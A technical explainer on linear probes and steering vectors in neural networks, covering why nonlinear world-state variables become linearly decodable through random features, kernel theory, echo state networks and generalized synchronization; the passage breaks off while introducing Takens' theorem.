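# Why nonlinear world states become linearly decodable, and what that means for steering

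## What do a linear probe and a steering vector each do?

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a neural network, fitted to predict some variable. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the network's internal numbers while it runs, to change its output. Both are standard tools of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. Researchers often use a probe's weights as the steering vector.

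A world state is the set of variables in the process that produces the data, such as the pieces on a board, the location of a ball, or a hidden cause known only through its effects. The network usually receives observations of that process, not the variables themselves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate this with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the input is a camera image, and the output is a motor command. The numbers the network computes in between may be enough to work out the robot's position on a floor plan. The best-known real case is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves. A linear probe recovers the board from its internal numbers.

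### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in steps called layers. A typical layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by matrices learned in training, applies a nonlinear function and outputs a new vector. An activation is the vector that the network computes for an input at a given layer and position. An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and a "direction" is a vector in that space. In Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096.

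Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the architecture behind present language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Layers do not replace this vector. They compute something from it and add the result, in two parts: an attention module brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, applies a nonlinear function at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the update, leaving out normalisation, as

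h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where ℓ numbers the layer and h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention part. This running vector is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the vector for the input token plus everything that the layers so far have added. So what an early layer writes can still sit in the stream thirty layers later, whether or not anything downstream depends on it.

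Recurrent networks, by contrast, take in their input one step at a time and feed their activation back in at the next step. People call that activation the network's state, which is different from the world state outside the network.

### Reading with a linear probe

The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of an image classifier and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. The network stays fixed throughout. For a numerical variable y the probe's prediction is

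ŷ = w·h + b,

where h is the activation, w a vector of weights and b a constant. Only w and b are fitted, and w is the probe's reading direction.

To fit them, a researcher needs a set of inputs for which the true value of y is known. Ordinary least squares picks the w and b with the smallest sum of squared errors. With thousands of weights this easily fits noise, so the usual choice is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights and minimises

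Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

For centred data, the closed-form solution is w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy, where the rows of A are the activations and I is the identity matrix. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), by Gurnee and Tegmark, used such probes on Llama-2 models to predict the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of people and works, from the residual stream at the last token of the name. The penalty λ must be chosen using only the training data. For instance, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses cross-validation within the training set to choose λ from twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000.

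For a yes-or-no variable, the standard probe is logistic regression. It passes the same weighted sum through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), to give a probability. Training finds the weights that maximize the likelihood of the true labels. With several classes, a softmax turns several weighted sums into probabilities. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima.

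All scores should come from held-out data, meaning inputs that played no part in the fitting. A variable is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it accurately on such inputs. For numerical variables the score is usually R-squared, which *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) defines as

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (mean squared error of always predicting the training mean).

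A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a useless one scores 0, and one that has fitted noise can score well below 0. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two networks that simulate Atari games, including a transformer called IRIS. In the game Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85. The same kind of probe scored −1.31 on raw pixels and −1.21 on a random network. A probe with all its weights at zero would have scored about 0, so the −1.31 means the fit failed on new frames. It does not prove that no weighted sum of pixels could locate the ball.

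The simplest score for a yes-or-no variable is accuracy, the share of correct answers. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) probed LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention module. They used true and false answers to quiz-like questions, split 4:1 into training and validation data. The probe on the best head reached 83.3% accuracy. They compared this with 50% for random guessing, but the benchmark averages 4.1 false answers for every 3.2 true ones, so always answering "false" would score about 56%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1, and the score doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common each class is.

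Even a properly measured held-out score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the variable may be predictable from shallow features of the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the space-and-time probes with predictors that use only counts of short strings in the name. These predictors reach a score of 0.16 for entertainment titles.

### Writing with a steering vector

Steering replaces an activation h by

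h̃ = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the altered activation. In a language model the addition normally happens at one chosen layer and again for each new token.

The vector v is usually either the weight vector w of a probe or the difference between two class means. The probe is a logistic regression fitted to separate activations with some property from activations without it. The difference between class means is the average activation over examples that have the property minus the average over examples that lack it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) builds both kinds of vector from only 50 positive and 50 negative samples.

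Training a linear classifier and taking the difference between class means can give different vectors. A classifier's weights serve to separate the classes, so they may include a dimension that contains only noise if this helps cancel the same noise in an informative dimension. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives this explanation and also measures how stable each vector is. Each probe was fitted five times, on different portions of the data. For the least similar pair among the five weight vectors, the median cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.82 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the mean differences, it was 0.99 in both models. So a probe's reading direction can differ from the writing direction, along which activations move when the variable changes and the rest of the world stays the same.

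Steering can have large effects. Li and colleagues chose the attention heads whose probes were most accurate and shifted those heads' outputs along directions associated with true answers. This raised the share of truthful answers given by Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

### What "nonlinear" can mean

People call a world state nonlinear for three quite different reasons, and it helps to have an example of each.

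The state may be a nonlinear function of the input. Suppose a stairwell lamp has a switch at either end and is lit whenever the switches are in different positions. The input is the two positions, each written as 0 or 1. Any weighted sum of them plus a constant, f, satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0). If lit is 1 and unlit is 0, the lamp gives 0 on the left and 2 on the right. So no linear probe on the input can read the lamp's state, even though the input fully determines it. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, a world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function extracts it from the raw input. In Zhang's Breakout data, a linear probe on raw pixels already predicts the paddle's position with an R² of 0.9989, so the near-perfect score for the paddle inside IRIS is no evidence that the network learned the position in this sense.

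The state's possible values may form a curved set. For example, a natural way to store the angle θ of a clock's hour hand is as (cos θ, sin θ), a point on a circle. If an activation contains that pair, a linear probe can read both coordinates. Editing the activation is harder, because the point halfway between three o'clock and nine o'clock is the centre of the dial, which doesn't represent any time. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists real cases, including circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, and spirals for numbers in other language models.

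The dynamics, meaning the rule that takes one state to the next, may instead be nonlinear. For example, an animal population, as a fraction of its maximum, might follow x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 − x_t). A population of 0.2 goes to 0.64 and one of 0.4 goes to 0.96, so doubling the start does not double the result. The state is still a single number, so a network that keeps x as one entry of its activation represents it linearly, however erratic the sequence is. The nonlinearity affects how the network computes and updates x.

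### Present, linearly decodable, used

Three claims about a variable and an activation are easily confused. Information about the variable is *present* if some function, however complicated, recovers the variable from the activation. The variable is *linearly decodable* if a weighted sum of the activation's components is enough to recover it. The network *uses* the information if later computation depends on it, so that changing what the activation encodes changes the output as a real change in the variable would. Lee and colleagues formally define decodability and use separately, each for a particular model, location in that model, feature and distribution of inputs.

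Information can become easier to decode even as some of it is lost. A layer can keep or lose information about the input but cannot add any, a result called the data processing inequality. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, for the class of the picture, the error fell from 99% at the raw image to 31% at the last block of layers. The layers had put information already in the image into a form the probe could use more easily. Layers can also leave information present but hard to decode linearly. At one late stage of DIAMOND, the other simulator in Zhang's study, a linear probe for the ball's position in Breakout scored −0.27, while a small nonlinear probe scored 0.91.

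A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found, because the two are trained separately. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) counts this separation among the method's main limitations. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe reads the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the representation there has no effect on the output. Effects begin near layer 36. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects and finds mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what affects the answer. Probes read the count accurately from final-layer object tokens, yet swapping those tokens between images no longer affected the answer. Swapping middle-layer object tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered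 little about the count from them. Those tokens may carry some intermediate signal rather than the count itself, but an intervention alone can't show which.

### The two questions

A linear probe can succeed even when the state is a nonlinear function of the input and the network has many nonlinear steps. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) observes that research has largely documented successful probes without explaining why deep nonlinear models should be linearly readable. Training can't be the whole explanation, because when Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%.

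A linear probe's accuracy does not guarantee that steering with it will change the network's predictions. Adding αw to an activation, where w is the probe's weight vector, raises the probe's output by exactly α‖w‖², but this would hold even if the network ignored the direction w. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports a case close to this in a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. A least-squares probe read off the probabilities of those states almost perfectly, but steering with it left the network's predictions virtually unchanged. A ridge probe with about forty times the reading error steered the predictions mostly as intended.

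## Why can a nonlinear feature map make a nonlinear variable linear?

A feature map is a function that turns an input into a vector, so that a linear method can use the vector instead of the input. In a neural network, the layers up to some point form a feature map, and a linear probe on the activations at that point is the linear method. If those layers have already computed the nonlinear part of a variable, the probe can compute the rest with a weighted sum. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this exactly.

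### Two hidden units

Let x1 and x2 each be +1 or −1, and let the variable of interest be their product x1x2. The product is +1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. This is the stairwell lamp example with different numbers, so no linear function of the inputs gives the product exactly. A rough linear fit doesn't help either, because when the four input pairs are equally likely, the product is uncorrelated with x1 and with x2. Least squares therefore sets both weights to zero, and R² is 0.

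Now add two hidden units that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(−x1 − x2).

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1 | x1x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | +1 | +1 |

The last two columns match, so x1x2 = h1 + h2 − 1. A linear probe on the hidden units, with both weights equal to 1 and a constant of −1, computes the product exactly.

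The hidden layer folds the square of inputs so that the two corners where the inputs differ both land on (0, 0), while the other two land on (2, 0) and (0, 2). The line h1 + h2 = 1 separates (0, 0) from the other two points. The fold requires the ReLU, because without it any weighted sum of hidden units would be a weighted sum of x1 and x2, however many hidden units there were.

The fold also loses information. It gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1) the same hidden values, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can recover x1 or x2 from those values. A map that keeps x1, x2 and their product linearly decodable needs more dimensions. The vector (1, x1, x2, x1x2) works, and every function of the two signs is a weighted sum of its four entries.

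### How separability grows with dimension

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 measures how much the extra room helps. Take p points in N-dimensional space and give each point one of two labels. There are 2^p ways to do this. A labelling is linearly separable if some plane through the origin has all the points with one label on one side and all the rest on the other. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Then the number of separable labellings is

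C(p, N) = 2 · Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} (p−1 choose i),

wherever the points lie. The proof, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out on a page, adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if a separating plane can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N−1) labellings have this property. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating the step gives the sum.

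A probe's constant counts as one dimension because it acts as a weight on an extra entry that always equals 1. The four corners of the square therefore have p = 4 and N = 3, and the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The two exceptions are x1x2 and its negative. Adding x1x2 as a fourth entry makes N = 4, and all 16 become separable. The two ReLU units with a constant also have N = 3, but they map two of the four corners to the same point, so the points are not in general position. Only eight labellings are separable in this case, including x1x2.

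With 20 points the change is steep:

| Dimensions N | Separable labellings of 20 points | Share of all 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,072 | 0.96% |
| 10 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 15 | 1,038,504 | 99.04% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), an earlier report on the same work, extends the count to any feature map. The count is unchanged when the vectors φ(x) replace the inputs x and N is the number of features, as long as those vectors are in general position. For example, it applies to quadratic curves in the plane, because a quadratic is linear in its coefficients. Cover also found that, when randomly labelled points arrive one by one, a linear classifier can separate an average of two points per adjustable weight.

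This result is about fitting labels, and it gives as much reason to be wary of probes as to be hopeful about them. An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe on it has 4,097 adjustable parameters. If the activations are in general position, the probe can fit any labels on up to 4,097 training examples, even random ones. A perfect fit can also leave the label of a new example undetermined. For 20 points in 10 dimensions, Cover's formula implies that 65% of the separable labellings have separating planes that disagree about which side a twenty-first point is on. A probe can predict a variable on new inputs only if the variable depends on the features in some regular way. Kernels provide a measure of that regularity.

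### Kernels and their function spaces

A kernel is a similarity function between two inputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors:

k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′).

For the map (1, x1, x2, x1x2), the kernel is k(x, x′) = (1 + x1x1′)(1 + x2x2′). A more common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its feature vector has infinitely many entries, but we can fit a predictor without computing them. The predictor has the form f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples xᵢ.

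*On the Approximation Properties of Random ReLU Features* (2018) notes that one can also choose the feature map first and define the kernel from it. So every layer of every network, trained or not, has a kernel, which is the inner product of the layer's activations for two inputs.

The kernel's function space, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the set of all functions f(x) = w·φ(x) where the weight vector w has finite length. The norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest w that produces f. The space is called "reproducing" because the inner product of f with the function k(x, ·) gives the value of f at x. The functions in this space are the variables that a linear probe on φ can read without error, and ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest weight vector the probe can use to read f.

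Shrinking the last entry of the four-entry map shows why the norm matters. If the map becomes (1, x1, x2, 0.01·x1x2), the space still contains exactly the same functions, but reading x1x2 takes a weight of 100 instead of 1, so its norm rises from 1 to 100.

### Random features

In the examples so far, someone chose the features with the target in mind. In 2007 Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, showed that random ones can do nearly as well. Their aim was speed. Standard kernel methods compare every training example with every other, which becomes very slow with half a million examples. Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel's long feature vector with a short random vector whose inner products come out almost the same. For a kernel that depends only on the difference x − x′, such as the Gaussian, the recipe is:

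1. Compute the Fourier transform of the kernel, that is, the mix of waves that add up to it. By a theorem of Bochner, the amounts in this mix are never negative, so after scaling they form a probability distribution p(ω) over wave vectors ω. For the Gaussian kernel, p is itself a Gaussian.
2. Draw D wave vectors ω1, …, ωD at random from p.
3. For an input x, compute cos(ωj·x) and sin(ωj·x) for each j, divide by √D, and stack the results into a vector z(x).
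4. Fit a ridge regression on z(x), exactly as one would fit a linear probe.

Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the inner product z(x)·z(x′) is the average of cos(ωj·(x − x′)) over the D draws. Each term has expected value k(x, x′), so the average approximates the kernel. For a given pair of inputs, the chance that the average differs from k(x, x′) by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2). With D = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 1.3%.

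Rahimi and Recht's own tests show that a wide, random feature map can work well for one target and poorly for another. On a regression problem from census data, random waves with D = 500 reached a relative error of 5% in 36 seconds, while an exact kernel machine reached 9% in 13 minutes. On a forest-cover classification problem, random waves had an error of 11.6% even with D = 5,000, compared with 2.2% for the exact machine. A second kind of random feature, which records the cell of a random grid that each input falls into, also had an error of 2.2%. Rahimi and Recht explain that smooth waves suit problems that call for interpolation, while grids suit problems closer to memorisation.

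The same idea applies to neural networks almost unchanged. If we replace the waves with units ReLU(w·x + b) whose weights are random, the feature map is an ordinary untrained hidden layer. The kernel for two inputs is then the product of a unit's values on them, averaged over the random weights. The method doesn't require computing this kernel.

Why should a random layer make a particular target linear? Write ψ_ω(x) for the value of a random unit with parameters ω. Any function f in the kernel's space is an average of such units with suitable coefficients:

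f(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)],

and for the best choice of β the mean square of β(ω) is exactly ‖f‖². Draw d units at random and give the i-th unit the weight β(ωᵢ)/d. The weighted sum is then a sample average whose expected value is f(x), like a poll of d voters. If no unit's value exceeds K in size, the expected squared error is at most K²‖f‖²/d. The draw doesn't depend on f. A different target in the same space needs different weights on the same units, and its error shrinks at the same rate.

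### The result for probes

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, turn this argument into a statement about probing, their Proposition 1. Let z(x) be a vector of k world-state variables that the input x determines. Suppose each of them lies in the kernel's function space with norm at most R, and no random feature exceeds K in size. Draw d features and divide each by √d to form f_rand(x). Then for any error ε and failure probability δ, if

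d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ),

there is, with probability at least 1 − δ, a matrix W for which the average of ‖W f_rand(x) − z(x)‖² over inputs is at most ε. The rows of W are linear probes. So once the map is wide enough, linear decodability comes free, and it is no evidence that the network learned anything about z.

The bound on the width grows with the square of the norm R. For two variables, features of the form √2·cos(ω·x + b) (so K² = 2), an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, the bound is 8,000 features when R = 1 and 800,000 when R = 10. This width is sufficient, but often larger than necessary. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a probe recovered two variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with a width of about 100. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the same dependence on the norm, with a number of features proportional to ‖f‖²/ε²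 for a root-mean-square error of ε. A probe with a small average error can still be far off on rare inputs, and the paper adds that a guarantee for every input requires a number of features that grows quadratically.

### Faint features, noise and penalties

Proposition 1 guarantees that good weights exist, but a researcher still has to find them from limited data, usually with a ridge penalty. Weights with a large norm are harder to find under these conditions.

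Return to the map (1, x1, x2, a·x1x2), where a is a small number. With n balanced examples the entries are uncorrelated, so ridge regression with penalty λ fits each one separately. The prediction it makes for the product is x1x2 multiplied by

a² / (a² + λ/n).

With λ/n = 0.001, the factor is 0.999 for a = 1 and 0.09 for a = 0.01. R² therefore drops from nearly 1 to 0.17, even though the activations still encode the variable fully and linearly. Noise in the activations has a similar effect. When a = 0.01, the probe needs a weight of 100 to recover the variable from the small entry, and that weight also amplifies noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a standard deviation of 1, as large as the variable's.

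In *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks*, Matsumura and Haga (2025) measured this effect in echo state networks, which are random recurrent networks where only a linear readout is trained. The input was a stream of random bits, and the target was whether the current bit differed from the one ten steps earlier, the same function as the lamp. The units used the tanh function, which is nearly linear near zero. When their inputs were very small, the readout failed completely. Above a certain input strength it suddenly worked, and that threshold grew as the cube root of the noise, so a thousand times more noise raised it only tenfold. One would expect a cube root if the curvature of tanh has to rise above the noise, because for small s, tanh(s) is close to s − s³/3, and only the cubic term can supply a product of two inputs.

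Replacing the noise with a ridge penalty gave a matching result because both add to the diagonal of the matrix that regression has to invert. Independent noise of variance σ² over T examples adds Tσ² on average. Matsumura and Haga found that the threshold remained even with no noise and no penalty. It moved lower when they computed with more digits, so rounding errors had been acting as the noise.

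### Which targets are cheap

The faint entry in the four-entry map is a simple example of a general pattern. Under a given distribution of inputs, a kernel splits into uncorrelated functions called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue η that measures how much of the features' variance it accounts for. For the four-entry map with uniformly random signs, the eigenfunctions are 1, x1, x2 and x1x2, and their eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and a². An eigenfunction scaled to unit variance has a squared norm of 1/η.

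Using methods from statistical physics, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked out how fast kernel regression learns each part. After P training examples, the fitted function contains on average a fraction

Pη / (Pη + κ)

of each eigenfunction in the target. Here κ is the ridge penalty plus a contribution from everything the regression has not yet learned. This is the ridge formula above with η in place of a². Eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues come in after a few examples, and those with small eigenvalues need many. If part of a target has an eigenvalue of zero, no amount of data helps, and that part acts as noise on the rest.

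The target matters as much as the kernel. Canatar and colleagues used one kernel to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were almost the same for both sets, but the error on 0s and 1s fell much faster because more of that target lay in the top few eigenfunctions.

Some eigenvalues become tiny when there are many inputs. Suppose a random ReLU layer with Gaussian weights receives 50 random signs instead of two. Its kernel depends on all the signs in the same way, so its eigenfunctions are products of some of the signs, and all products of the same number of signs share one eigenvalue. If the kernel is scaled so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, each of the 1,225 products of two signs has an eigenvalue of at most 1/1,225. There are about ten billion products of ten signs, so each has an eigenvalue of at most about one ten-billionth and a squared norm of at least ten billion.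 Real inputs are less regular, but Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, show that eigenvalues from idealised distributions can bound how learnable a target is on real data.

The same point holds for any feature map, including a trained one, by a counting argument. The ten billion products are uncorrelated, so the R² values for predicting them linearly from d features add up to at most d. With 4,096 features, the average R² over all the products is below one in a million. A network of that width can make some of them linear, but it won't get the right few by chance.

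### Why the limit says little about a given network

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that random features can fail on a target as simple as one ReLU neuron. The inputs are Gaussian vectors in d dimensions (d now counts inputs, not features), and the target neuron has a weight vector of length d². For some such neuron, a weighted sum of r random features can reach a mean squared error of 1/50 or less only if r times the largest weight grows exponentially with d. This holds for almost any features, even deep random networks, as long as they aren't exponentially large. Gradient descent, by contrast, learns single neurons easily. Proposition 1 still holds in this setting, but it doesn't guarantee a good fit at any practical width, because the target's norm is exponentially large or the target lies outside the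 function space. A trained network could represent the same variable in one hidden unit, and a probe could then read it with a single weight.

Random features do better on polynomials of low degree. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that a wide network can learn these from random initialization, with a size that is exponential in the degree but not in the number of inputs. So random features may well make a world-state variable linearly decodable without training if it depends on a few simple interactions, but probably not if it depends on many inputs jointly or changes sharply in a high-dimensional space.

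For targets that lie well within the space, the number of labelled examples can matter more than the width. The survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) reports that, for squared error and n examples, on the order of √n·log n random features are enough for the error to fall at the best possible worst-case rate, proportional to 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, that is roughly 900 features, up to a constant factor. The survey credits the earliest such result to a follow-up paper by Rahimi and Recht, which needed a number of features proportional to n.

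We can't predict from this what a probe will find in a particular network. The network's designers choose its width, and nobody knows the norm of, say, one square of the Othello board in a given layer's kernel. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore leave open the empirical question of whether the limit describes networks with a few hundred or a few thousand features. The evidence so far is mixed. Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network made its classes easier to read. But Zhang's probe found the ball in Breakout only in the trained network, not the random one, so width alone can't explain that success.

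The obvious control is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network, with the ridge penalty chosen separately for each. Random features often have low variance, so a penalty that suits the trained network can make the probe fit poorly on the untrained one. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty for an untrained vision transformer by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance, the probe's R² rose from 0.33 to 0.66.

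Proposition 1 also assumes that the input determines the state, which is often false. For example, a single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so no feature map of that frame, however wide, can supply the direction.

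## How does a network that sees only part of the world come to hold its whole state?

Two successive frames of Breakout show which way the ball is moving, so a network with some memory of earlier frames can hold more information about the game than its current input contains. Even an untrained recurrent network with random weights keeps a trace of past inputs. Under certain conditions, that trace determines the whole state of the world, although the network may receive only one number per step.

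### Reservoirs

Echo state networks, which Matsumura and Haga used in their experiments, are the most common kind of reservoir, meaning a fixed recurrent network with a trained readout. Hart (2022), in *Generalised Synchronisations, Embeddings, and Approximations for Continuous Time Reservoir Computers*, gives their update, which in the notation used here is

x(k+1) = σ(Ax(k) + Cz(k) + b).

Here x(k) is the network's state at step k, a vector of N activations. The input is z(k), and σ is a function such as tanh, applied to each entry. The entries of A, C and b are random and stay fixed.

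The input comes from a world whose state m(k) follows a deterministic rule, m(k+1) = φ(m(k)). The network receives only z(k) = ω(m(k)), usually a single number, where ω is the observation function. In an example from *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (Louw and Ortega, 2025), the world is everything that drives the weather and the observation is the temperature at one place.

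For a smaller example, take a hand on a dial that moves a quarter turn at each step. Its angle is θ and the observation is cos θ, which is the same for θ and −θ, so one observation can't fix the hand's position. Now feed the observations to two linear units. The first copies the latest observation. The second halves its old value and adds the latest observation. After many steps they hold

x1 = cos θ,
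x2 = cos θ + ½ cos(θ − 90°) + ¼ cos(θ − 180°) + … = 0.8 cos θ + 0.4 sin θ.

Therefore sin θ = 2.5·x2 − 2·x1. Together the two units hold the hand's full position, although the current input never included sin θ.

### The echo state property

The activations can reflect the world only once the effect of their starting values has gone. A network has the echo state property if, in the long run, its state depends only on its input history. In *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models*, Singh and Raman (2025) require that the gap between two runs shrink to zero when they receive the same inputs but start from different states. Louw and Ortega require that every infinite input history have exactly one sequence of states that fits it.

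Both versions hold if the update is a contraction. Let x and x′ be the states of two runs at the same step. The term Cz + b is the same in both, so it cancels when we subtract. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so it never moves two numbers further apart. Hence

‖σ(Ax + Cz + b) − σ(Ax′ + Cz + b)‖ ≤ ‖A(x − x′)‖ ≤ ‖A‖·‖x − x′‖,

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. If c = ‖A‖ is below 1, the gap after k steps is at most c^k times the original gap. With c = 0.9, a hundred steps reduce it to less than 0.003% of its first size. (A change that someone makes to the state midway fades in the same way, which matters for steering.)

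All entries of a tanh network's state lie between −1 and 1, so two states with N entries are never more than 2√N apart. If two state sequences fit the same infinite history, their current states differ by at most c^k·2√N for every k. Because c < 1, that difference must be zero, so an infinite history determines the current state.

The property can fail without contraction. Under the update x(k+1) = tanh(2x(k)), a start at 0.5 leads to about 0.96 and a start at −0.5 to about −0.96, so the two states never converge. Hart gives a continuous-time example with an input, in which two units that received one coordinate of a circular motion settled into four different patterns from four starting points. But contraction isn't strictly necessary. A linear network has the property if all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in absolute value, even if ‖A‖ is larger than 1.

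A related property is fading memory, which means that the state depends continuously on the input sequence and that inputs from the distant past have little effect. Researchers have often equated it with the echo state property. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, work out which of these notions imply which. The echo state property implies fading memory when the space of possible state sequences is compact, as it is for a tanh network whose state space is a closed cube.

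### Generalized synchronization

Once the network has forgotten its start, its state depends only on the observations so far. If the world's rule φ can run backwards, the present world state m determines all the earlier ones, φ⁻¹(m), φ⁻²(m) and so on. It therefore determines every past observation, and so the network's state. In other words, there is a function f with

x(k+1) = f(m(k)),

where x(k+1) is the state just after the network has taken in z(k). This is generalized synchronization. For the dial, f(θ) = (cos θ, 0.8 cos θ + 0.4 sin θ).

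The argument works only if the world's current state determines its previous one. Under the population rule x → 4x(1 − x), both 0.2 and 0.8 lead to 0.64. A network that remembers the previous population will be in different states in the two cases, although the world is in the same state, so no function f can map the world's state to the network's.

One can find f from the update itself. The state now is the update applied to the state one step earlier, so f must satisfy

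f(m) = σ(A f(φ⁻¹(m)) + Cω(m) + b).

Hart, Hook and Dawes (2020), in *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks*, show when this equation has a solution. Their Echo State Mapping Theorem assumes that the world states form a compact manifold (roughly, a smooth surface of any dimension that is bounded and has no edge). It also assumes that φ is smooth in both directions, ω is smooth, and σ is bounded with a slope between 0 and 1. If

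‖A‖ < min(1, 1/‖Dφ⁻¹‖∞),

there is exactly one continuously differentiable f that solves the equation, and the network's states converge to it from any start.

The quantity ‖Dφ⁻¹‖∞ is the largest factor by which one backward step of the world can stretch small distances. A turning hand doesn't stretch distances, so the factor is 1 and the condition is just ‖A‖ < 1. If the world halves some distances at each step, the backward step doubles them, and ‖A‖ must be below ½. Hart and colleagues point out that when φ is a short time step of a continuous motion, the factor is close to 1 and the condition is hardly stricter than ‖A‖ < 1.

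The proof starts from any guess for f and puts it into the right-hand side to get a new guess. Each round corresponds to one more step of input. Now compare two guesses:

1. Their values get closer by a factor of at least ‖A‖ in each round, for the same reason as two runs of the network do.
2. Their slopes also pick up the slope of φ⁻¹, by the chain rule. The gap between them is therefore multiplied by at most ‖A‖·‖Dφ⁻¹‖∞, which the condition keeps below 1.

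By Banach's contraction mapping theorem, all guesses converge to a single f. When σ is curved, the second step has an extra term because the slope of σ varies. Hart and colleagues omit this term from their proof, but the conclusion still holds because the term shrinks to zero as the values converge.

A network can synchronize with the world without holding its state. For example, if C is zero, every condition of the theorem is met, but no input reaches the network and f is constant. We need f to be an embedding, which means that it is smooth, never gives two world states the same activations, and has a derivative that doesn't send any nonzero direction to zero. A smooth function then maps the activations back to the world state. *Data-driven cold starting of good reservoirs* (2024) calls a reservoir "good" if it has this property.

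### Takens' theorem

The classic embedding result, which Floris Takens published in 1981, involves no network at all. Suppose the world state has q dimensions, and list 2q + 1 successive observations:

Φ(m) = (ω(m), ω(φ(m)), …, ω(φ^{2q}(m))).

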